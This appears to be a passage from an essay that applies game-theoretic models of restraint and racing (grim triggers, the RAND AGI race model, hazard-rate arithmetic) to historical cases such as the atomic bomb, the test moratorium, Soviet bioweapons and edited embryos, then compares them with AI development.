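A fixed yearly chance doesn't account for rivals holding back because they fear what the others would do next. If two petrol stations on the same road both keep their prices high, each earns 3 a week. If only one cuts its prices, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both cut their prices, each earns 1. In any single week this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both should cut their prices.

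But the stations meet again every week. Suppose each keeps its prices high until the other undercuts once, and from then on always undercuts. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. A station that cheats earns 5 once and 1 a week afterwards, while a station that complies earns 3 every week. If δ is the value today of receiving 1 next week, complying is better when

3 / (1 − δ) > 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

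which is true for any δ above one half. The folk theorem of game theory generalises this result: if a game has no known last round and the players care enough about the future, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation. As Abraham and colleagues note, a known last round spoils it. Nobody can punish cheating in the final week, so both stations cheat then. That leaves nothing to lose by cheating in the week before, and so on back to the start.

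The punishment works only because the cheated station is still in business next week. If Colin seizes the gun and gains a decisive strategic advantage, Rose can't punish him afterwards. Similarly, suppose a petrol station that undercuts once can take over its rival and earn 6 a week for ever. Complying is then worse than undercutting at every value of δ. A more patient station is more tempted to cheat, because it puts more value on a long monopoly.

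Punishment can still work if seizing takes time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that speeds up gains a lead, but its rival stays in business and can speed up too. If the risk of disaster is below a ceiling, the two can keep pace with safety research forever if and only if both prefer that to an all-out race. A grim trigger enforces the arrangement, meaning that if either firm speeds up, both race from then on. But when the risk is low, the firms would rather race, so the threat of a race does not deter them.

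When the danger is greater, restraint can survive even if the firms take longer to discover cheating. With the growth and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples and a constant risk of disaster, their formulas imply that raising the risk by 29 per cent roughly triples the longest delay that restraint can survive.

Real people may not do this arithmetic. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, two players who always chose Safe could each expect 59 points, whatever the maximum risk. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect 61 points when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only about 27 when it was 60 per cent. Yet players chose Unsafe only a little less often at 60 per cent than at 10 per cent.

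### When waiting is worth more than seizing

If nobody can punish a successful seizure, a rival has to compare what the gun would bring now with what continued restraint is worth. Suppose each year in which nobody holds the gun is worth 1 to Rose, and she values next year at 0.97 of this year. Let h be the yearly chance that someone else seizes the gun, after which she gets nothing. If V is the value of waiting, she gets 1 this year and, provided nobody else has seized the gun, faces the same prospect next year:

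V = 1 + 0.97(1 − h)V, so V = 1 / (1 − 0.97(1 − h)).

Seizing the gun is worth 15 to her, after allowing for the chance that it blows up. She should wait as long as V is more than 15.

If nobody else would ever seize the technology, waiting is worth about 33. A 2 per cent chance each year that someone else seizes it reduces this to about 20, so she should still wait. At 5 per cent, waiting is worth only about 13, so she should seize it. The turning point is about 3.8 per cent.

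This calculation gives losing a value of zero, which favours restraint. If living under somebody else's gun is worth −15, against +15 for holding it, the turning point falls to 1.9 per cent, so Rose should seize the gun even at a 2 per cent risk.

Adding rivals now does more harm than the half-lives suggested. If there are five rivals and each has a 2 per cent chance of giving in each year, Rose faces a 7.8 per cent chance a year that at least one of the other four will. Waiting is then worth only 9.5 to her, and the same is true for everyone else, so all five should reach for the gun immediately and their restraint wouldn't have a half-life of seven years. Even with three rivals, the chance that one of the other two gives in is just above the turning point, so with these payoffs waiting makes sense only when there are two rivals.

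#### Does patience help?

It seems obvious that patient people would find waiting easier, but that depends on how the gun pays. Its benefits might come all at once, like loot, or as a secure yearly income for whoever holds it. Suppose the two kinds of prize are equally valuable to someone with Rose's patience of 0.97. The highest yearly risk at which it still makes sense to wait is then:

| Value of next year compared with this year | Prize comes all at once | Prize is a secure yearly income |
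|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| 0.97 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 | 5.7% | 1.2% |

A patient person will pass up loot to enjoy many more peaceful years. But if the gun brings lasting safety and power, a patient person has more reason to take it, because restraint could fail at any time. Patience also favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, but there the reason is that a race becomes more dangerous as it continues, and patient firms care more about future danger.

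#### How expected failure comes early

Suppose Rose and Colin each have a 2 per cent chance of giving in, which is low enough for both to wait. But both know that in exactly ten years the chance will rise to 5 per cent, perhaps because the gun will be easier to reach. Waiting will then be worth less than seizing, so both will reach for the gun, and each will have an even chance at a prize worth 15.

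A year earlier, Rose can seize the gun and get 15. If she waits, she gets one more peaceful year and then the scramble, which together are worth only about 8, so she should seize it in year nine. Colin can work this out too, so the scramble moves to year nine. The same argument then applies to year eight and to every earlier year back to today. Both therefore reach for the gun now, although the present risk alone would give neither of them a reason to.

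The argument depends on the rivals knowing when the rise will come. If it could come in any year, with a chance of less than about 3.6 per cent a year, both rivals should keep waiting. An announced deadline, such as the expiry of a treaty or the completion of a rival's factory, can therefore do more damage than a vague expectation that restraint will fail one day.

Looking ahead can also help people stop, as it does for the two firms in *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh when each can see at once that the other has stopped. Beyond a certain level of technology, a firm would want to stop if its rival had. A firm that reaches this level therefore knows that stopping will end the race, so neither firm goes any further. A firm that stops there keeps its profits, whereas someone who waits a year too long in the gun room loses everything.

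### RAND's model

The model by Abraham and colleagues combines most of these considerations. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated pace with less attention to safety. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B, which is smaller but still positive. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the danger this creates.

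Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. One country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 6 | 4 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 8 − c | 6 − c |

Accelerating improves a country's prospects by 2 in either column, before counting the cost. In general this gain, which can be called k, is

k = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If k is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater than k, they are in a trust dilemma, and a country should keep to the baseline if it is more than k/c sure that its rival will. With k = 2, the country must be more than 67 per cent sure if the danger, c, is 3, but only more than 10 per cent sure if it is 20.

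In the right-hand column the shared danger cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, so a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too.

#### Adding time

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. AGI is a one-time event that ends the game, so they don't rely on the folk theorem. Here a is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, while their report uses p for the chance that it doesn't. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI: C each if both keep to the baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

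If each country has to commit to one pace for the whole game, mutual restraint is stable when

a(k − c) < (1 − a)(C − F).

The left side is the benefit of accelerating when AGI arrives, and the right side is what a country loses by accelerating in the meantime. The less likely AGI is to arrive in any given round, the more the interim returns count. This makes cooperation easier, as Abraham and colleagues conclude, but only if a country gains more in the interim by holding back, so that C is greater than F. If k = 2, c = 1 and C is 0.1 higher than F, restraint is stable only when the chance of arrival is below about 9 per cent per round. If k = 2, c = 3 and F is 0.1 higher than C, it is stable only when the chance is above about 9 per cent. In the second case, a distant AGI makes cooperation harder, because countries can gain from going faster for a long time before the danger arrives.

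The result changes if the countries can respond to each other. Under a grim trigger, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate until AGI arrives. Cooperation is stable when

c + (C − D)(1 − a)/a > ak + (1 − a)(F − D).

If the interim returns are all equal, the condition simplifies to c > ak, where a is the chance of AGI arriving in each round. A country that cheats has an advantage for only one round before its rival catches on, so it gains k only if AGI arrives in that round. But it faces the extra danger, c, no matter when AGI arrives. With k = 2 and c = 1, a single decision would be a prisoner's dilemma, yet over repeated rounds the countries can still cooperate as long as a is below 50 per cent.

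A round lasts as long as it takes a country to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving within a year. If the countries check on each other once a year, a country gains by cheating. If they check every three months, the chance that AGI arrives before the other side responds falls to about 20 per cent, and cooperation is stable. Punishment can therefore support restraint when accelerating is only a step towards the decisive move, provided the rival finds out before the last step.

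This arrangement can break down as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of arrival stays constant, but acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If k is greater than c and both countries know in which round the chance will pass 50 per cent, both will accelerate in that round regardless of what happened earlier. The threat of punishment then no longer deters either country in the round before, and by the same reasoning cooperation fails in every earlier round. If c is greater than k, cooperation doesn't fail in this way, because neither country wants to accelerate while the other holds back. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* similarly argues that in a trust dilemma, two sides that are sure of each other don't strictly need treaty enforcement.

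The model has other limits. In it, AGI always arrives, so a country can build it slowly but can't choose not to build it. The danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and both agree on how great it is. The model includes only two countries, and a third would also have to be watched and deterred. Abraham and colleagues list most of these limits. They don't estimate the interim returns, although cooperation over a long race depends on them. When AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any given round, the condition for cooperation reduces to C being greater than D, which is not the case if faster development makes both economies richer in the meantime.

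Root reaches a gloomier conclusion in his later work for RAND. In his models, repeated play, "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the competition between the United States and China worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology.

### What raises the hazard

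A falling cost makes the gun more tempting and brings it within reach of more people. If the lower cost raises the net value of seizing the gun from 15 to 20 for Rose, the highest yearly risk she can tolerate falls from 3.8 to 2.1 per cent. Each new entrant also raises the chance that someone gives in. If another rival joins the first two every five years, and each has a 2 per cent chance of giving in each year, the half-life of restraint falls from 17 years to about 12.

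The hazard rises as the technology nears completion because there is less time to catch cheating, and because a rival that was too far behind to try may come within reach of the lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that when competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. That kind of restraint may seem secure for years and then end quite suddenly.

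A change of leader is dangerous even if most leaders are restrained. Suppose a country gets a new leader every five years, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being someone who will seize the gun. That alone creates an average risk of about 2 per cent a year. Changing leaders also brings back the minimum risk that prevents restraint from lasting for ever, because one leader's good behaviour doesn't bind the next.

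### What lowers it

Habit may lower the hazard if years of restraint give people routines, institutions and some trust in each other. This effect is hard to distinguish from luck, or from rivals who were calm all along, because all three produce the same record of restraint.

Inspection lowers the hazard by shortening the time in which someone can cheat unnoticed. It may also do so by showing nervous rivals that their estimate of h is too high. If Rose believes the yearly risk is 5 per cent when it is really 2, accurate information is enough to change her best choice from seizing to waiting.

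Safer alternatives make waiting more valuable. If each year without the gun is worth 1.5 to Rose instead of 1, she can tolerate a yearly risk of 7.2 per cent instead of 3.8. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses such a bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can be self-enforcing, since each side loses something by breaking it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is within certain limits.

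Stopping all technological progress wouldn't necessarily lower the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, note that many studies treat stagnation as perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, progress can reduce the danger by bringing solutions sooner, or by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the rate of progress that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. Their argument concerns a planner who chooses safety policy for everyone, though, and the people in the gun room have none. Progress may also make guns cheaper as it improves safes.

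## What rivals did with earlier dangerous technologies

Since 1939, rivals have had several dangerous technologies within reach, and historians know a good deal about how long they left them alone. Restraint took several forms. A state can decline to build a weapon, build it without testing it, or test it but never use it in war. A state that is the only owner can also decline to exploit its monopoly. In the gun room, that would mean holding the only gun while the others make their own.

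### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German government began a uranium research programme in April 1939, as Quinn (2014) recounts in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had physicists who could see that a bomb might be possible. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a Pole working in Britain, who at first tried not to think about the idea. In a 1985 passage quoted in The Independent, he says he had feared that somebody else would build the bomb but had never imagined building it himself. By early 1944 he was working on it at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

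A memorandum that two refugee physicists wrote for the British government records the reasoning that changed such people's minds. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated that about a pound of separated uranium could explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. (The amount needed was actually much larger.) They had no information that Germany was working on such a bomb, and thought it quite possible that nobody there had thought of it. But they argued that a German plant could be small enough to escape notice, that no shelter would protect a city, and that the only effective reply would be a similar bomb. Since making one would take months at best, Britain had to start before it knew whether Germany had. They thought the bomb might be unsuitable for attack because of the civilians it would kill, but recommended starting work even if Britain never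 meant to use it that way.

Frisch and Peierls faced a trust dilemma in which no side could see what the others were doing. They would have preferred a world without the bomb, but from Britain they could not tell a hidden German project from no project at all, so German restraint could not have reassured them.

American scientists were most afraid of a German bomb in mid-1942. In June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence to support this and was assuming that German physicists knew what he knew. At about the same time, the Germans concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody was likely to finish one during the war, so they kept their project small while the Americans began building factories. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, describes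 a continuing dispute over whether the German physicists were reluctant, incompetent or short of industrial support. On any of these accounts, the Americans were racing against a German project that had made little progress.

They found this out slowly. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this while any contrary evidence remained unexplained. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies across Europe, captured German research papers in Strasbourg. Quinn reports that Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, wrote years later that the papers were irrefutable proof, but at the time he wanted confirmation. Groves didn't accept the conclusion until the Allies had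 seized the German scientists and their equipment in the spring of 1945.

Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, the only scientist there to leave once the German threat had gone. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, says Groves had remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He says the most common reason other scientists gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his example couldn't influence the people most likely to follow it.

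Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, as reviewed by Ross (2026), argues that when Harry Truman became president in April 1945, the atomic bomb project was already continuing on its own, and those running it neither sought nor needed his input.

The beginning of this episode supports the models of fear, because uncertainty about a rival was enough to make people who disliked the bomb build it. The end fits them less well. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that quickly learns its rival has stopped will stop too, but the Americans carried on after learning, at least seven months before their first test, that Germany was out of the race. The model has only one rival, though. The United States was still at war with Japan and already wary of the Soviet Union, and a bomb built out of fear of Germany could also be useful against them.

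### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only nuclear power from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Asterisk, *How Long Until Armageddon?*). Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, had warned that the lead would last no more than three or four years (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). They thought that only international agreements could provide safety after that. The alternative was to use the monopoly to prevent anyone else from getting the bomb.

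#### The Baruch Plan

The American government first tried to reach an agreement. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a panel guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's materials and plants for making atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch presented a version of the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. He added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

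Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and only then consider how to check compliance. Under Baruch's plan, by contrast, the United States would give up its stockpile once the authority could make sure nobody else was able to build a bomb, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes. So each government wanted the other to take the risky step first. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect.

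Soviet documents suggest that better drafting would not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained that Soviet diplomats looked weak because they seemed to oppose all inspection. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then suggested proposing permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved, but the crash programme continued, which is how a committed aggressor behaves in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

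Stalin may have been an aggressor in their sense, or only frightened. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood Truman would not give up his. Stalin's refusal fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which he would have built the bomb whatever Truman did, while his view of Truman fits a trust dilemma in which neither side had any trust. Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, leaned towards the prisoner's dilemma interpretation in October 1946. After a private talk with a Soviet diplomat, he concluded that halting American bomb production would do nothing to make the Soviets accept inspection. Nobody tried a halt, so we can't tell from the record which interpretation is right.

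#### Why there was no preventive war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the United States should use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. His case for a safe first strike was that a war against an opponent that couldn't reply in kind would be terrible, but much less so than a later war between two nuclear powers. Winston Churchill, then out of office, held similar views.

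Historians disagree about how seriously the American government considered preventive war. The Office of Net Assessment study finds no serious contemplation of it in these years and only a few open advocates. But Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found military papers that show more interest. In December 1947 an official board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States prepare to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this, and marked the relevant paragraphs before sending him the report. The historian Marc Trachtenberg also argues that the impulse towards preventive war was stronger than many scholars realise, according to a discussion of his work in H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly review forum, though two of the three reviewers thought he overstated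 it. Gentile's documents are hard to reconcile with the Net Assessment study's finding, but they fall well short of showing a decision to attack.

Truman rejected the idea of preventive war and wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". In 1950, when the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly, the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college after he recommended a preventive war in an interview.

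One explanation for this restraint is that the strike was riskier than Russell supposed. The United States had few bombs and had sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe. A military study in 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of the country's industry but would not break its people's will to fight, and might strengthen it. On these figures, the bomb did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The Office of Net Assessment study argues, however, that a government that wanted such a war could have built more bombs and kept a larger army. It attributes the restraint mainly to a moral aversion to starting wars, which Americans felt strongly after Pearl Harbor.

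Both explanations are probably partly true, but later events favour the first. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it believed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly on the same grounds. Iraq was too weak to retaliate by occupying allied territory in Europe. States seem more willing to attack a weak rival that is seeking nuclear weapons than a strong one.

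Uncertainty about when the Soviets would test a bomb may also have helped restraint last, since a vague deadline weakens it less than a known one. A president who thinks he has years left can put off a horrible decision until it is too late to make it. The Soviet test came almost four years sooner than American experts expected, according to a dissertation by Houghton.

### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

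By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had hydrogen bombs, and public alarm about radioactive fallout was growing. On 31 October that year the three governments began talks in Geneva on a permanent test ban. The Americans and British stopped testing when the talks opened, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. There was no treaty or inspection. Each side held back because the others did, the talks might succeed, and nobody wanted the blame for bringing back the fallout.

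The arrangement weakened well before it ended. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did. That December President Eisenhower said the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce it first. France had never joined, and exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that they would resume nuclear tests in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The Soviet Union was confronting the West over Berlin and was well behind the United States in long-range missiles. It announced the resumption at the end of August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September, after a pause of two years and ten months. More than 50 tests followed in little over two months, including the largest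 man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

These tests were impossible to hide, and Khrushchev didn't want to hide them, since they were partly meant to impress his opponents. So the end of the moratorium doesn't fit well with models in which restraint fails because cheating is invisible. The moratorium was vulnerable because responding took so long. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later, but its next large series in the atmosphere began only in April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet one had begun. The Americans noticed the Soviet tests at once, but the Soviet Union finished its whole series before they could respond in kind. This kind of delay is what makes cheating advantageous in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. President Kennedy concluded that he should never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

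Under the grim trigger in the same model, one breach ends cooperation for good. In this case, the rivals restored some cooperation in less than two years. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They remained free to test underground, where detection was harder. The first side to break restraint had gained a lead but not a final victory, because the round of testing left both sides intact and able to bargain.

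### The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. He gave up little, because germs are slow and hard to control on a battlefield and the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. Cheap biological weapons would mainly have helped poorer countries. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, committed every country that joined never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The treaty created no inspectorate, and a country that suspected cheating could complain only to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

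The Soviet government already had a biological weapons programme and expanded it after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme, studying diseases including anthrax, smallpox and plague. Some Soviet officials appear to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Vaccine research and weapons research use much of the same equipment, so even an American laboratory that complied with the convention could look suspicious.

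In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The American government accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention but couldn't prove it. The extent of the Soviet weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, twenty years after the treaty was signed, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

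So the treaty never restrained the Soviet Union from building weapons. This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can hide their progress for a long time. In a trust dilemma, a country that comes to suspect its rival should arm as well, yet the United States did not restart its offensive programme after Sverdlovsk. Its choice looks more like the version of the gun table in which waiting is best whatever Colin does, so a state that doesn't need the weapon can leave it alone without trusting its rival.

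### Edited embryos, 2015 to 2018

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so any resulting child can pass the change on. Many people feared its medical and social consequences, though it is not a weapon and gives nobody power over anybody else. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it feasible for any well-equipped laboratory that could work with a fertility clinic. That April a Chinese group reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

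In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human gene editing in Washington said in a statement that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Laboratory research could continue. The statement was not binding, although many countries had their own laws or regulations. Researchers held back mainly because of concern for the children, their own reputations and their institutions' rules.

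Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, began assembling a team in June 2016, was recruiting couples by March 2017, and had forged the ethical approval. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Simpler methods could already prevent the father from infecting the children. The summit's line had held in public for a little under three years, but within little more than a year He was actively preparing to cross it. Several scientists abroad knew something of his plans, and none stopped him.

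This is close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse. He thought the procedure was safe and beneficial enough to try when most of his colleagues did not, and it took only one such person for it to happen. He probably wanted the credit, but he was not racing a rival who would have dominated him by going first. He also cited a 2017 report by the American National Academies, which was written to limit such trials but said they might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions.

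He Jiankui's announcement brought condemnation and no immediate rush of imitators, unlike the thought experiment, in which the others are supposed to lunge for the gun once one person grabs it. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to do something similar, and Russia's health ministry called it premature. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Unlike the people around the gun, scientists worked under authorities who could punish them, and declining to copy He made nobody less safe.

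### Different kinds of restraint

| Kind of restraint | Who held back | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building an atomic bomb | Nobody who thought one was feasible and affordable | Hardly at all | Fear of a German bomb |
| Exploiting a nuclear monopoly | United States | 4 years, 1 month | The Soviet bomb ended the monopoly |
| Testing nuclear weapons | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 2 years, 10 months | Soviet resumption |
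| Building biological weapons | United States, from 1969 | Unbroken, as far as is known | – |
| Building biological weapons | Soviet Union | Not at all | – |
| Starting pregnancies with edited embryos | Researchers worldwide, after the 2015 statement | Just under 3 years | One scientist's decision |
| Using nuclear weapons in war | Every nuclear state | 81 years so far | – |

The durations measure different things. The moratorium and the 2015 statement failed, whereas American restraint during the monopoly lasted until the monopoly ended. Had the monopoly continued, that restraint might have failed in the sixth year or never, so four years is a minimum, not an estimate of its natural lifetime.

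States have refrained from using weapons for far longer than they have refrained from building them. This is because a state can build a weapon secretly, gain some protection at once and suffer no penalty for years, but if it drops one on a city, the whole world will know and it may face retaliation within the hour. Tests fall between building and use because they are often easy to detect but kill few people directly, and nobody goes to war over them.

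The thought experiment starts with a gun that nobody has touched, so its closest historical parallels are decisions about whether to build a dangerous technology. The long nuclear peace is a less close parallel because it began only after several countries had built nuclear weapons.

### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. One explanation is deterrence. A government that attacks a nuclear power, or its close ally, has to expect nuclear retaliation. Deterrence explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union armed opposing sides in many wars but avoided a large direct war with each other.

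Deterrence explains restraint less well in wars against countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, and neither used a nuclear weapon. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had them, so its leaders presumably did not expect a nuclear response. The second explanation is that a norm has developed, often called the nuclear taboo, and leaders regard these weapons as unfit for use even when they could use them without being punished.

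The norm may have started with Truman. According to Ross, Wellerstein argues that Truman believed Hiroshima was a military target and that the Nagasaki bombing surprised him. The day after Nagasaki, he ordered that no more bombs be dropped without his permission, citing the horror of killing so many people. He then resisted giving the armed forces custody of the bombs. During the Korean War he transferred a small number to them, apparently to win the military's support for dismissing General Douglas MacArthur, but he kept sole authority to order their use. Wellerstein thinks these decisions helped establish civilian control and the habit of not using nuclear weapons.

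The two explanations are hard to separate because they reinforce each other and because leaders had other reasons to hold back. In Korea, American commanders had few suitable targets and wanted to save their limited stockpile for a war in Europe, where the Soviet Union might have responded, and allies would have objected. The best evidence for a norm is that leaders held back even in wars they were losing to opponents who could not retaliate. However, nuclear powers have kept spending heavily on forces that can survive an attack. They would hardly need those forces if they trusted the norm, so this spending is the best evidence for deterrence.

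Luck may also explain why nuclear weapons haven't been used since 1945. If the yearly chance of use had been a constant 1 per cent, the chance of getting through 81 years without it would have been about 44 per cent. The record makes a yearly chance of several per cent unlikely, but it is consistent with both a very safe world and a moderately dangerous one.

### The races nobody remembers

These episodes are famous largely because somebody abandoned restraint or seemed about to. When rivals consider a technology and quietly drop it, there may be no programme, scandal or archive to study. Historians know how little Germany did towards a bomb only because Allied soldiers captured its laboratories, papers and scientists. If Germany had made the same decision in peacetime, the evidence might be a few forgotten memos.

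We can't estimate how often restraint succeeds from these five episodes, because historians may write about failures more often than successes. If restraint succeeded in exactly half of all cases, and historians wrote about every failure but only one success in ten, about 91 per cent of the recorded cases would be failures. These proportions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The episodes also aren't independent. Three concern nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow are the main rivals in three.

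Secrecy biases the record in the other direction, making restraint look more successful than it was. Someone listing successful agreements in 1988 could reasonably have included the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating, and today's list may contain a similar mistake. Historians will also never find a past technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to study it.

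## Where AI resembles the gun and where it does not

The gun is a finished weapon in plain view, and it makes no money for anyone while it lies on the table. Little of that is true of AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, lists the differences from nuclear technology that scholars mention most often: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it advances unusually fast, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has made governments agree about its dangers. The review argues that the comparison is still useful, because we learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The gun comparison is useful in the same way, because each difference between the gun and AI changes a particular result from the gun room.

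### The rivals build the gun themselves

Companies build AI one model at a time, so unlike the gun, it can't be seized in a single move, and rivals can respond between models. This makes restraint easier, because a rival that cheats gains a lead instead of an immediate victory, and the threat of punishment can work as it does in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues.

Because AI is built in steps, it also allows a kind of restraint that is impossible with the gun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by Joe Carlsmith in which AI is safe as long as its abilities stay below the level that developers know how to handle. Developers could build up to that level, wait for safety research to raise it, and then continue. To do this, they must recognize the level before they pass it and be able to stop, and a race makes stopping harder.

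AI differs from the gun because no single step in developing it looks like a grab. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country could add data centres and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that its rivals never see a sudden change to react to. He also gives reasons why this may not matter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty makes it more careful. Rivals could also start with small reprisals to show where their limits are.

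Small reprisals take time, though. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence. Building in steps therefore helps only while rivals have time to respond to one step before the next.

AI developers can also see only part of what their rivals are doing. Brundage notes that outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country or company has, because advanced chips come from few suppliers and large data centres are conspicuous. It is much harder to tell what that power is being used for. Rivals can therefore see roughly how close the race is, but not whether anyone has stopped. In the race models, knowing how close the race was often made teams more reckless, while knowing whether others had stopped was most likely to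 help them stop too.

### Waiting costs more each year

People can leave a gun on a table for years without losing anything. Restraint is harder with AI because unfinished AI already has paying customers and military uses, and each improvement attracts investment in the next. Brundage expects slow procurement, caution and a preference for human control to delay armed forces' use of AI, but he thinks the disadvantages of delay will become intolerable as other states go ahead.

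In the earlier example, each year without the gun was worth 1 to Rose. With a 2 per cent yearly risk that someone else would seize it, waiting was worth about 20 in total and seizing was worth 15. If restraint costs her 0.26 a year in lost income, waiting and seizing are worth the same. If the loss grows every year, she should eventually stop waiting, even though nobody has become more aggressive. If both rivals can predict when she will reach that point, their restraint may collapse much sooner, as it does before an announced deadline.

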